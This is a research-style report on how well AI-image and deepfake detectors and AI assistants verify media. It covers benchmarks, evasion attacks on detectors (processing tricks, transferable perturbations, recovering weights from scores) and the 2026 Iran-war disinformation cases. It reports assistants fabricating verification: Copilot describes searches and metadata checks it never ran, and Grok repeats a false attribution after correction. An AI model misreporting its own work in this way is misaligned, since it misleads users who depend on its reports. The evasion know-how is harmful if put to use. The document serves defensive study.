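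Other kinds of free tools make different errors. *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which two investigators with law-enforcement experience tried six of them. Three were forensic tools, which highlight oddities in compression or noise for a person to interpret, and they led to many false alarms. The other three were AI classifiers, which raised fewer false alarms but missed more fakes. The investigators' own judgment was much more accurate than the AI classifiers. The comparison between the two groups of tools is only rough because they were tested on different sets of pictures.

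### Fakes that have already circulated

A much larger test, *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), used 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 authentic photographs of related subjects. Many of the AI images came from fact-checking sites such as Lead Stories and Snopes. Human reviewers confirmed every label using evidence such as the creator's admission, the original photograph or a published investigation. The researchers did not use a detector to choose the images; doing so would have biased the sample towards fakes that detectors catch.

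They tested 24 systems. Ten were conventional detectors, and the others were AI models that can also explain their answers in words. The table shows the ten detectors' results at a threshold of 0.5, on images with the surrounding text and buttons cropped out. The last column is the likelihood ratio of an "AI" verdict, which is the second figure divided by the first.

| Detector | False-positive rate | AI images caught | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
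|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | 1.7% | 22.8% | 13.3 |
| B-Free | 3.1% | 36.3% | 11.6 |
| OmniAID | 5.8% | 30.8% | 5.3 |
| DDA | 8.5% | 37.7% | 4.5 |
| PE-336 | 8.6% | 20.5% | 2.4 |
| AIDE | 12.4% | 21.3% | 1.7 |
| DRCT | 14.1% | 29.7% | 2.1 |
| PGC | 14.6% | 15.5% | 1.1 |
| Effort | 20.7% | 28.0% | 1.4 |
| CO-SPY | 26.5% | 33.5% | 1.3 |

A flag from PE-518 or B-Free is useful evidence that an image is AI-generated, but a flag from PGC is almost worthless because PGC flagged authentic photographs nearly as often as fakes. A pass from any of the ten detectors is weak evidence that a picture is authentic. PE-518, for example, passed 98% of the authentic photographs but also 77% of the AI images.

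The systems often missed the same fakes. For 222 of the 600 AI images (37%), at least three quarters of the 24 systems classified the image as real. At least eight of the ten detectors among them made that mistake on 314 images, just over half. When several detectors all label an image real, an assistant should therefore not treat their results as independent confirmations.

Small edits were especially hard to detect. The researchers had the original photograph for 20 edited pictures, and in 17 of those cases most systems accepted both versions. In one case, two parked vehicles had been removed from a picture of a storefront, and somebody had submitted the edited picture as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems accepted the original and rejected the edited version.

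Yu and colleagues also ran the ten detectors on existing benchmarks, where most did far better. PE-518, which the researchers trained themselves, had an average AUC of 0.986 on those benchmarks and 0.566 on the new images. Some decline is unsurprising, because fakes that needed a fact-check are probably harder to detect than average. But the authentic photographs came largely from news sites, so the false-positive rates may be higher for pictures that people have compressed and reposted.

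A detector's false-positive rate can vary widely from one set of pictures to another, even at the same threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector Effort flagged 13.6% of the real pictures in one benchmark as AI-generated and 97.8% in another. A rate from a vendor's website or a research paper therefore means little without a description of the pictures used to measure it.

Cropping 126 of the AI images from the full post or collage to the picture itself raised the share that the ten detectors caught by 5 percentage points on average. AIDE's share rose from 11.9% to 34.9%. Detectors typically reduce their input to a square a few hundred pixels wide, so captions and buttons leave fewer pixels for the picture. These surroundings can also cause errors apart from the space they take up. PE-518 caught 13 of the 126 in the full posts, 16 when the researchers only blurred the surroundings, and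 18 after cropping.

Cropping lowered the share by 12.8 points for the eight general-purpose AI models in the test, because it sometimes removed a visible watermark or a caption that revealed that the image was fake. An assistant should therefore keep the full screenshot for its own reasoning and send the cropped picture to the detector.

### Blurred and compressed photographs

Most viral pictures have lost quality by the time anyone checks them, and several 2026 studies link this loss to false positives. Pandey tested AEROBLADE, a detector that uses autoencoder traces, with a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives. When he blurred real photographs slightly, the detector flagged 48% of them. A blurred photograph has little fine detail to lose, so it comes through an autoencoder almost unchanged, much as an AI picture does.

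Training can prevent much of this. Pandey trained his own detector on data that included blurred real photographs labeled "real". It wrongly flagged 5.0% of blurred real photographs as AI-generated, compared with 29.8% for a version trained without them. But when real photographs were re-saved as medium-quality JPEGs, his detectors still wrongly flagged between 14.9% and 18.6% of them. SimLBR's false-positive rate stayed between 3.7% and 5.7%, so the problem isn't inherent in all detectors.

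*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found a similar pattern in a combination of five detectors. The combination misjudged 106 of 2,000 images, with 66 false positives and 40 false negatives. The typical misjudged image had 28% less data per pixel than the typical correct one, which means it was more heavily compressed. Contrast, sharpness and the number of pixels made no measurable difference.

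*Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) ranked 50,000 real images by a detector's score. The images that the detector scored as most fake included a soft, low-resolution photograph of a brown bear and an impressionist painting of a cat, both of which lack the fine texture of a sharp photograph. The detector in effect measures how unusual an image's texture is, and AI generation is only one possible cause of unusual texture.

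The companies behind the tools in NewsGuard's test attributed their errors to image quality. ScamAI's Ng said detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real image. ZeroGPT's Baroud listed resizing, compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting as causes, and said pictures from conflict zones often have several of these. If so, false positives will be most common for the eyewitness pictures that people most want to check. Netanyahu's café video, which is slightly blurred, is a likely example.

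### Video and sound

Some video detectors score individual frames as if they were photographs. Others analyse how the picture changes from frame to frame, which can reveal errors that no single frame contains. Audio detectors analyse either the raw sound wave or a chart of its frequencies over time. They struggle especially with skilled impersonators, because the fake voice is still a human one.

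*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, many through the non-profit detection site TrueMedia.org. Freely available detectors had an AUC 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. One audio detector's AUC fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing (0.5). Commercial detectors did better but were still less accurate than trained human analysts.

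The audio results need some caution because commercial detectors helped determine some of the labels they were later scored against. When the team couldn't trace a recording, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

Detectors have since become better at judging images than video. The system in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* reached an AUC of 0.915 on the 2024 images, but at strict thresholds it missed about three quarters of the fake videos. Lin and colleagues tested detectors on 232 political images and 173 political videos, and most did markedly worse on the videos. The best academic or government detector had an AUC of about 0.75 for images and 0.74 for video. Paid tools generally did better than free ones, perhaps because their makers update them more often.

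### Where detectors do well

Results this poor can give the impression that detection is hopeless, and some experts have argued as much. Livernoche and colleagues disagree, and they have good evidence. They trained a fairly small network on their collection and tested it on six generators that it had never seen. It caught at least 96.8% of the pictures from five of them, while wrongly flagging only 0.5% of real pictures. The exception was Recraft v3, where it caught 70.1%. (Some of the unseen generators had close relatives in the training data, such as a later version of Ideogram.)

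On social media images from around the 2025 Canadian federal election, the detector correctly passed 97.6% of 1,057 real images and caught 86.5% of 163 fakes, with about 25 false positives and 22 misses. The likelihood ratio of a flag was therefore about 36, far higher than for any detector in WildAIGC-Bench. The same type of network, trained on the older GenImage collection, caught only 4.3% of the fakes. The difference came entirely from the training images, so recent and varied training data can make a detector much better than its predecessors.

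The election test was probably easier than WildAIGC-Bench. The team had to label the images themselves and left out those they couldn't classify, which may have removed some of the best fakes. The training collection also focused on fully generated images, and the researchers say they still need to add edited ones. Newer generators have also appeared since 2025.

Some detectors work well on images from recent generators, even after compression. In *DailyBench* (2026), a detector called FPD remained nearly perfect on images from Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image 2 after strong JPEG compression. Its accuracy was lower for some other generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 (73.8%).

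Detectors are most dependable when they have been trained on images from the generator in question and nobody is trying to evade them. A platform that checks uploads for the output of a few popular generators may well meet both conditions. Someone who asks about a single viral picture usually can't tell whether either condition holds.

### When the camera itself uses AI

Detectors sort pictures into "real" and "AI", but many ordinary phone photographs now involve some AI. A modern phone often merges several quick exposures and uses neural networks to remove noise and blur. Von Stryk and Keuper point out that these networks resemble those in image generators, so they may leave similar traces.

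Most of this processing only cleans up what the sensor recorded, but some of it can invent detail. Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* that phones are starting to use generative AI for digital zoom and night photography. In one of their examples, AI brightened a dark picture of a QR code, and the code no longer worked. The phone's owner would have had no reason to doubt that the photograph was authentic.

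There is some evidence that the processing phones apply to photos makes detectors less accurate. For *Deepfakes*, Keuper and Keuper (2025) photographed the same scenes with an iPhone 13 mini in good and poor light. In poor light, where the phone does more processing, the accuracy of one frequency-based detector dropped by 50%. They describe the experiment as a small proof of concept.

Von Stryk and Keuper looked for the same effect in their much larger collection. If AI processing causes false positives, detectors should wrongly flag more photographs from phones that use more of it. Only two of the twelve detectors followed that pattern, four showed the opposite, and six showed no clear difference. Newer phones may have produced fewer false positives for some detectors because they remove noise that those detectors mistake for a sign of AI. But only 0.03% of the photographs with a known phone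 model came from phones released in 2021 or later, so the test provides almost no evidence about current phones.

Even a perfect detector would need a definition of "real". Von Stryk and Keuper count a photograph as real if a camera captured a physical scene, whatever processing the phone applied, and as fake only if a generative model created the content. This definition works for a night photograph in which the phone has reduced the noise, but it's harder to apply to a zoomed picture in which the phone has invented the lettering on a distant sign. NewsGuard's light edits were also borderline. NewsGuard's prompt was for better lighting and a blurred background, and a phone's night and portrait modes do much the same automatically.

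Masud and colleagues want to make it possible to recover a photograph as it was before AI processing. A verifier could then compare the two versions and see whether the phone only brightened a sign, for example, or changed its wording.

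## How detectors are evaded and how their output is misused

Blur, compression and unfamiliar generators make detectors fail by accident. People also cause failures on purpose, either to pass off a fake as a real photograph or to discredit a real one that embarrasses them.

Evasion methods differ mainly in how much the attacker knows about the detector. Ordinary image processing requires no knowledge of it. A computed perturbation, a pattern of pixel changes usually too faint to see, requires a copy of the detector or of a similar one. An attacker without a copy can query a public detector many times and learn from its outputs.

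### Ordinary processing

Forums, photography blogs and image-tool websites are full of advice on making AI pictures look less artificial, and much of it isn't about detectors. For *WildFakeToolBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 public sources and used a language model to turn the advice into 156 small programs that run on an ordinary computer. The programs change properties such as colour, texture and size. The researchers built them without feedback from the detectors they later tested.

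They ran each program on 105 pictures from five generators, with five settings per picture, and discarded results that differed too much from the original. An attack succeeded if the detector classified any of the remaining versions as real. The table shows how many pictures each detector caught before processing and how many it still caught after the program that worked best against it.

| Detector | Caught before (of 105) | Caught after the best program | Success rate of the best program | Average success rate, all programs |
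|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeVLM | 101 | 55 | 45.5% | 3.2% |
| SIDA-13B | 99 | 74 | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| AIDE | 85 | 0 | 100% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72 | 24 | 66.7% | 21.9% |
| FakeShield | 64 | 34 | 46.9% | 11.6% |
| CommForensics | 48 | 2 | 95.8% | 21.8% |

Every detector was vulnerable to at least one program, but most programs had little success, and a program that worked on one detector often failed on another. For example, one program got 25% of the pictures past SIDA-13B but only 4% past FakeVLM.

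Li and colleagues also tried combinations from a pool of eight effective programs. For every detector, some combination worked on more than 80% of the pictures it had caught. Finding it could require testing up to 1,275 versions of a picture, so the 80% figure describes a worst case, not the chance of success on the first attempt. That worst case is realistic for a public detector, because an attacker can keep uploading versions until one passes. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a newsroom uses has much poorer odds.

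The test contained no real photographs, so a detector that labeled every image AI-generated would have seemed impossible to evade. The results are therefore not enough to conclude that SIDA-13B is the best of the six detectors.

### Perturbations computed against a known detector

An attacker with a copy of a detector can calculate how each pixel affects the score, then change many pixels very slightly in whichever direction helps. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) reports this attack on three detectors that use autoencoder traces. The perturbation makes an AI picture change more when it passes through the autoencoder, as a photograph would. Pictures altered to fool one of the detectors tended to fool the others, which work on the same principle, and the attack still lowered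 detection accuracy considerably after the kind of degradation that pictures undergo online.

Keeping a detector secret offers only partial protection, because small changes to an image that fool one detector often fool others the attacker has never seen. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested five detectors of manipulated faces, allowing changes of at most 9 brightness levels out of 255. Their strongest attack succeeded 99.6% of the time against the detector it was computed for and 89.8% against the others. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) describes earlier work in which the same change, applied across frames and videos, also fooled unfamiliar detectors. Developers can now test for this weakness with *RAID* (2025), a public collection of images that researchers optimised against several detectors at once.

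### How far adversarial training carries

The usual defence is adversarial training. Developers attack their own detector, add the altered pictures to the training data with the correct labels, and retrain it. In experiments by Young and colleagues at Microsoft, this cut the success rate of black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't see inside the detector, from 41% to 2%.

The researchers report the result in a footnote without naming the detector or the attacks, and they claim only that such training should help against "less sophisticated attacks". Serrano and colleagues better test how far the protection extends. They trained detectors against three attacks, or two of the three, and tested them on familiar and unfamiliar material. The table gives the success rates of attacks computed on the same type of detector.

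| Training | Attack success, same dataset | Attack success, different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 85.7% | 53.0% |
| Trained against all three attacks | 1.1% | 59.1% |
| Trained against two, tested on the third | 29.7–35.7% | 55.5–68.1% |

The 1.1% closely resembles Microsoft's 2%. Leaving one attack out of the training raised the rate to about a third, and on a different dataset the training gave no protection at all. (The figures for the different dataset partly reflect ordinary mistakes, because the success rate counts every attacked picture that the detector gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong anyway.)

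Even the 1.1% is probably optimistic. Serrano and colleagues computed the attacks on the original detectors, but a determined attacker would compute new ones on the retrained version. In *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, Yao (2026) attacked an adversarially trained detector, and the attacks still succeeded at least 90% of the time with changes of up to 2 brightness levels in 255, and every time with changes of up to 8. Microsoft's figure is believable for attacks like those in the training data, but it doesn't show that retrained detectors would resist new ones.

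Young and colleagues also point out that as a detector improves, people trust it more, so a fake that gets through does more harm.

### Why confidence scores help an attacker

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes attacks that use scores as generally stronger than attacks that use only labels. Scores let an attacker see the effect of small changes. If a public detector returns only "AI" or "real", most small changes to a fake leave the label at "AI", so the attacker learns little from them. If the detector instead returns a score of 0.97 for "AI", and then 0.96 after a change, the attacker knows that the change helped and can build on it.

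Scores can also give away the detector itself. The formula that turns a raw output z into a score also works backwards:

z = ln(score / (1 − score))

In many detectors, z is a weighted sum of features from a publicly available vision model such as CLIP. Each reply gives one equation in the unknown weights, and Yao proves that enough suitable replies determine them exactly. The attacker can then use the weights to build a private copy of the detector and compute perturbations against it unnoticed. In one of Yao's experiments, the copy's scores were practically identical to the original's after 2,048 queries.

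Young and colleagues recommend giving detectors only to trusted partners, limiting the number of queries and withholding the scores. Yao's results suggest that withholding scores does little by itself. Attacks succeeded 91–100% of the time on three CLIP-based detectors that returned scores. When two of these detectors replied only "real" or "AI", the attacks still succeeded every time, given enough queries. Letting the detectors abstain on doubtful pictures cut the success rate to 0% for two of the three detectors and 9% for the other. Yao warns that a different attack might still work, and the experiments included no commercial service.

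This creates a conflict for an AI assistant, because honest users benefit from knowing how confident it is. The assistant could state its confidence in the overall verdict, which also depends on tracing, and withhold the detector's raw score. That would help less with an unpublished picture, because tracing finds nothing and the verdict depends almost entirely on the detector.

Yao also derives a limit that applies to every detector that sees only pixels, however well its developers train or hide it. Take the average "real" score that the detector gives to real photographs, and subtract the highest average that an attacker can obtain for edited AI pictures. The largest gap that any detector can guarantee is:

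best possible gap = smallest total-variation distance between real photographs and edited AI pictures

Total-variation distance measures how much two collections differ statistically, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If editing could make AI pictures statistically identical to photographs, the distance would be 0 and no pixel-based detector could reliably tell them apart. Yao checked the formula for this detection limit only on toy images of six binary pixels, so the limit for real pictures remains unknown. The limit doesn't apply to evidence outside the pixels, such as an earlier copy on the BBC's channel.

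### Making authentic pictures look fake

Perturbations can also make a detector flag a real photograph as AI. In one of Yao's experiments, this worked every time with changes of at most 2 brightness levels out of 255. When the attacker had built the perturbation for another type of detector, none of 122 correctly classified real photographs came out as AI, although 45 of 117 AI pictures came out as real. This is limited evidence from one detector, but it suggests that an attacker may need to know which detector people will use to discredit a photograph this way.

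In a much simpler "reversal" attack, someone runs an authentic picture through an AI tool that makes a trivial edit or produces a near copy. A detector or watermark checker then correctly reports AI in the new file, and the attacker presents that report as proof that the original is fake. Because the report is correct, improving the checker's accuracy only makes the deception more convincing. The earlier, unaltered picture defeats the attack.

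A case from Gaza shows how this can work without a checker. In April 2024 somebody used AI to alter a photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital so that he seemed to have a third leg. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that the altered picture then circulated as proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. Tal Hagin, the analyst who also commented on the Netanyahu video, traced the picture to the original photograph, but it kept circulating.

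### Fabricated forensics in the Iran war

On 1 March 2026 a strike hit Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran. Erfan Kouchari photographed the scene for the Student News Network, an outlet affiliated with the Iranian state, and outlets including the Telegraph and the Guardian published his pictures. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist then posted "heatmaps" of the pictures along with output from Gemini and ChatGPT, and concluded that the pictures were very likely all AI-generated.

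anlen and Alimardani (2026), of WITNESS, investigated the claim in *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*. A forensic heatmap normally highlights the irregular parts of a picture. Nikos Sarris, a researcher at MeVer, told them that these highlighted nothing meaningful, and that AI-image detectors typically judge a picture as a whole anyway. İlke Demir, who runs the start-up Cauth AI, believed the heatmaps were themselves AI-generated. Their legend read "Low / High / Map".

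Kouchari responded by posting original and edited versions side by side. The edited versions were heavily processed but showed the same three people in the same positions. This was reasonable evidence, though an AI editor could also make a plain-looking "original" from a finished picture.

A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, provided stronger evidence by photographing the same scene seconds later from another position, with different victims in the frame. Vakili worked for the same picture agency, Parspix, so the two were not fully independent. The French agency ABACA distributed their work but had also distributed the SalamPix fakes, so its name alone would not have shown that the pictures were real. But a forger would have needed two consistent sets of pictures of the same place and moment.

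On 9 March the New York Times published Arash Khamooshi's photograph of crowds in Tehran after Mojtaba Khamenei was named supreme leader. An X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute declared the photo fabricated and posted an error-level analysis as evidence. This method resaves a JPEG and maps how much each area changes. A pasted area may stand out because its compression history differs from its surroundings'.

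The account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, with the app's interface still visible. A screenshot has its own compression history, so the map wasn't reliable evidence about the original photograph. The account also posted a "normal map", a technique from 3D graphics that turns changes in brightness into coloured patterns and can't detect AI. The journalist Craig Silverman, who documented the error, calls this kind of display "forensic cosplay". The thread drew more than 600,000 views.

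TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation* reports that some of the accounts spreading the accusation also dated the photograph to 2020. The two claims are hardly compatible, since no AI generator could have made such a picture in 2020. An assistant shown a heatmap should ask which tool produced it and from which file, and look for the best available copy of the picture. Asking about the file would have been enough in the New York Times case.

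### How large is the liar's dividend?

The liar's dividend is the benefit wrongdoers get from general doubt about what is real. It can work without a successful forgery, as long as the audience knows forgery is possible. ASL19's *Iran's Information War* (2026) describes Iranian propaganda that dismissed authentic broadcasts as AI fakes while using AI to invent fires on an American aircraft carrier. Some opposition accounts abroad made the same accusation when the Iranian foreign minister posted a photograph of graves for children killed in the Minab school strike. Alimardani and Rigot report that later checks confirmed the photograph was authentic.

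In April 2026 a commentator posted an AI-made picture of blood-soaked Tehran streets as evidence of the January killings. Alimardani and Rigot argue that this helped the Iranian government, which could use the discredited picture to cast doubt on genuine records of the killings.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five survey experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, on how much politicians gain from such doubt. According to Williamson's summary in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, politicians facing a scandal kept more support by falsely calling the story fake than by apologising or staying silent. The tactic worked less well when there was video of the wrongdoing. It was at least as effective as an ordinary denial, but it was uncertain whether it was more effective, so much of the benefit may come from the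 denial itself. Fact-checking could remove the gain.

Video may be losing some of its protective effect. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed people a video of a politician's apparent misconduct, followed by either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. People who saw the false claim rated the politician's leadership higher than those who saw the apology, apparently because more of them thought the video was fake. The claim had no direct effect on their trust in the media. Because an apology admits guilt, the experiment doesn't show whether claiming a deepfake works better than a simple denial.

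The politicians in these experiments only made claims. A forged heatmap might persuade more people, as anlen and Alimardani expect, but the experiments didn't test that.

### What similar attacks on provenance cost

Most attacks on detectors have a counterpart that works against provenance evidence, and several of these are just as easy. Inventing a provenance history for a file, however, is much harder than fooling a detector.

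| Attacker's aim | Against a detector | Against provenance evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hide that AI made a picture | Cheap with free software, if the attacker can test the result | Very cheap for a manifest, which a screenshot removes; a strong watermark takes more skill |
| Learn from a public tool's replies | Many queries, possibly thousands | Many queries to a watermark decoder |
| Make a real picture look AI-made | One edit in an AI tool | The same edit, which can add a truthful AI watermark or manifest |
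| Prevent a match with an earlier copy | No counterpart | Often cheap, by cropping or perturbing the picture |
| Forge a signed origin | No counterpart | Moderate to high: a stolen certificate or a compromised device |
| Invent an old copy or a second witness | No counterpart | High: other people must cooperate, or someone must tamper with their records |

An image's history is hardest to fake when other people hold the records. Baig and Kietzmann showed that SalamPix got false origins accepted, but SalamPix was already a regular supplier to photo agencies.

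Young and colleagues expect the most capable attackers, such as governments, to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. They still call a digital signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real picture is fake. A signature would have done little for Kouchari. It could have proved that the file came from a photographer working for a state-affiliated outlet, but his accusers already knew that, and it was a reason many people doubted him. Vakili's pictures were better evidence because they showed the same scene and came from another camera.

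## How AI assistants perform when asked to verify an image

Anyone who doubted Kouchari's photograph of Niloofar Square could look for other pictures of the scene and find Vakili's. If they asked an AI assistant instead, they would rely on it to run that search and report the result accurately. Tests since 2025 have found assistants failing at both.

### Ten press photographs

In the summer of 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven AI models ten photographs by photojournalists. The models were OpenAI's o4-mini-high and newly released GPT-5, and versions of Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. The researchers asked whether each picture was real and who had taken it, where and when. Reputable outlets had published all ten pictures, so a fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly by following links from a reverse image search.

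Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reports that only 14 of 280 queries (5%) produced the right place, date and photographer. GPT-5 did best, but it got all three right only slightly more than a quarter of the time. The models got places right more often than dates, and dates more often than photographers. A model that got the place wrong often got the rest wrong too.

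The models made mistakes mainly because most of them apparently didn't search with the picture itself. They described it in words, searched for those words and refined the search as results came in. This worked for Perplexity on a photograph of flooding in Valencia, Spain. It picked out a number plate with part of a blue European Union band, southern European buildings and muddy brown water, identified the flood of October 2024, and then found the photographer. That was the only one of the ten pictures it got completely right. Grok noticed many of the same details in the Valencia photograph but gave too much weight to a T-shirt that read "Venice Beach" and placed the flood in Venice, Italy.

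A description also fits many pictures. The model o4-mini-high mistook a photo of a kitchen in Morocco wrecked by the September 2023 earthquake for one of a kitchen in Kharkiv, Ukraine, damaged by shelling. "Partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" describes both. The image fingerprints a search engine uses would probably have distinguished the two photos.

Reading a picture for clues is more useful when no earlier copy exists. The investigative group Bellingcat found that o4-mini-high and two related OpenAI models outperformed Google Lens at working out where pictures were taken. Most of the models in the Tow Center's test could read blurred signs in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest, which gave them the exact location. Bellingcat's Foeke Postma uses such models to interpret details he might miss, then checks the leads himself.

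### Empty searches and invented ones

Every model called at least one of the real photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so with six. The models often justified this by saying that no news organisation had published the picture. GPT-5 said of a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza that a "thorough reverse search" had not found it at any reputable outlet or agency, and that such a striking scene would probably have appeared in press coverage if it were real.

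The reasoning is sound if the search is good. Lead Stories used a similar argument about the picture of Netanyahu in front of apparent war plans. Suppose a search never finds a new fake on a news site but finds 70% of published news photographs, about the share for which reverse image search returned anything in the 2024 test described earlier. An empty result then has a probability of 30% for a real photograph and 100% for a fake, so the likelihood ratio is 100 / 30, or about 3.3 in favour of a fake. If a search by description finds the exact picture only 5% of the time, the ratio is 100 / 95, or about 1.05, and an empty result is almost no evidence of a fake. GPT-5 seemed to search with the image itself only sometimes, and a user who reads "thorough reverse search" can't tell which kind of search it ran.

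Sometimes there was no search at all. Asked about a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, Copilot produced a detailed report claiming that it had:

- extracted Exif metadata, although the file was a screenshot that contained none
- searched Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex
- used a Bellingcat tool that estimates location from shadows
- checked public records at the US Copyright Office

The report concluded that a "John Smith" had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow on 23 June 2025.

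A report of a search that never happened is worse evidence than a poor detector score, because it could read the same for any picture, while the score at least depends on the file. The report also looks like provenance evidence, so a user who sensibly trusts tracing more than detectors may trust it most. A link to a page that contains the picture is much harder to fake, because the user can open it. GPT-5 provided some correct links of this kind, which helps explain why it did better than the other assistants.

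When given more computing time through "Deep Research" or extended thinking, the models answered more questions but weren't necessarily right more often. They were more likely to decline or express uncertainty without Deep Research.

### The graves at Minab

Most of the Tow Center's pictures were months or years old. The photograph of fresh graves in Minab, which Iran's foreign minister posted in March 2026, was only days old when people asked assistants about it. The graves were for victims of the 28 February strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school.

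AI Incident Database's *Minab Hermud Cemetery* records that Gemini and Grok identified the photograph as disaster imagery from Turkey or Indonesia. The Indonesian answer came from Grok, which told users that the graves were in Jakarta, according to Factnameh, in *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*. At other times Grok gave a different explanation of the same images. (Neither source names the versions of Gemini or Grok.)

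Researchers confirmed the location with satellite images and other pictures of the cemetery. Human Rights Watch (2026) put together this sequence for a single plot about 3.5 km from the school:

| Date | Evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Satellite image | Workers have begun preparing the soil |
| 2 March | Video from the state news agency IRNA | People are digging graves |
| 2 March | Aerial pictures | At least 100 new grave sites, 83 of them being dug with heavy machinery |
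| 3 March | Photographs of the funerals | Crowds beside the graves, with 14 caskets already in place in one picture |
| 4 March | Satellite image | Rows of fresh individual graves |

Reuters found the cemetery a different way, using satellite data that reveal disturbed ground over a large area. The cemetery stood out in the data from the days after the strike. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes row after row of 20 rectangular holes.

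The satellite images matter most because opposition accounts were accusing Iranian officials of fabricating the photograph. An IRNA video alone could not have refuted that accusation, since the state owns IRNA. The satellite images, from the commercial company Planet Labs, showed the ground changing in the right place during the right days. They couldn't show who was in the graves, and Human Rights Watch could not establish that all 100 were for people killed at the school.

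If the photograph had come from Jakarta, somebody could have produced a copy from before March 2026, as fact-checkers did with the Tianjin clip. No such copy could exist, because the graves did not exist before then. Gemini's and Grok's answers implied that the picture was older, so users had good reason to ask for an earlier page showing it.

Grok made the same kind of error with a video from the school. It told users that the footage showed a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, and then a 2021 attack in Kabul. Later on 1 March, it told some users that the footage was recent and came from Minab, as BOOM found.

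Corrections didn't always help. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* describes how Grok attributed a real video of burning drainage canals in Tehran to a 2017 wildfire in Los Angeles. Users posted footage of the 2017 fire for comparison, and X's head of product told Grok to revise its answer based on a correction on the platform. Grok repeated the claim, partly on the grounds that it had found no verified reports of the exact scene, and dismissed the Persian signs in the video as edits.

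The wording and language of a question also changed the answer. Factnameh describes an AI-made video of missiles raining down. Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and supplied a date when asked in English, but connected it with Gaza when asked in Arabic. Alex Mahadevan advised Factnameh's readers to ask narrow questions, such as which signs are legible or which details are too blurred to identify, instead of "Is this real?" That is good advice, but most people will still ask the simple question, so an assistant could split it into narrower ones itself.

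### Fakes that assistants accepted

The Minab errors concern authentic media, but NewsGuard tested AI-generated videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which puts a small moving logo on its videos. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) made 20 Sora videos illustrating false claims and removed the logos with a free tool. They asked three assistants "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video, with and without the logo. The table lists the assistant versions that The Decoder presumed NewsGuard had used.

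| Assistant | Missed without the logo | Missed with the logo | Told the user it couldn't detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (Grok 4) | 38 of 40 (95%) | 30% | 13% of tests |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini (Gemini 3 Flash) | 31 of 40 (78%) | 0% | 10% |

NewsGuard counted a refusal to answer as a miss, so some of these misses may be reasonable abstentions. The test also included no real videos, so an assistant that called everything AI-generated would have got a perfect score. Even so, many of the answers were wrong. ChatGPT and Gemini said that news sources supported a fake video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old. Grok attributed a video that still had the logo on it to "Sora News", which doesn't exist.

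Part of the problem was that ChatGPT had no tool for detecting AI-made videos and pictures. OpenAI acknowledged to NewsGuard that ChatGPT couldn't identify them, but ChatGPT's answers rarely included this information. Gemini had a tool for detecting pictures made with Google's own models, and it recognised all five that NewsGuard made with Nano Banana Pro, even after the visible watermark was gone. Two months earlier, AFP (2025) had reported that Gemini and Copilot wrongly identified a protest picture made with Google's model as genuine.

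The lack of detectors only partly explains the assistants' failures. NewsGuard already knew that every claim in its videos was false, so a good search for the supposed event might have exposed the video without analyzing its pixels. The assistants seemed to search for fact checks more thoroughly when the logo was visible, even though they needed the search least then.

Full Fact ran a longer trial with claims that were circulating at the time. From February 2026, its reporters put a neutrally worded question to several AI models shortly before publishing each fact check, and asked again afterwards. They used Grok 4, ChatGPT 5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. In five months they recorded 39 major errors.

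Each of the 39 is an entry in a list, and one entry can cover wrong answers from several models. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so the 39 can't be turned into an error rate. Still, the list shows which errors were common. Of the 33 entries from before the fact checks appeared, 27 concern pictures or video:

| Error | Entries |
|---|---|
| AI-made or edited media accepted as real, or given a false description | 14 |
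| Footage or a picture assigned to the wrong place, date or event | 10 |
| A video game or television drama accepted as real footage | 2 |
| Authentic footage called AI-generated | 1 |

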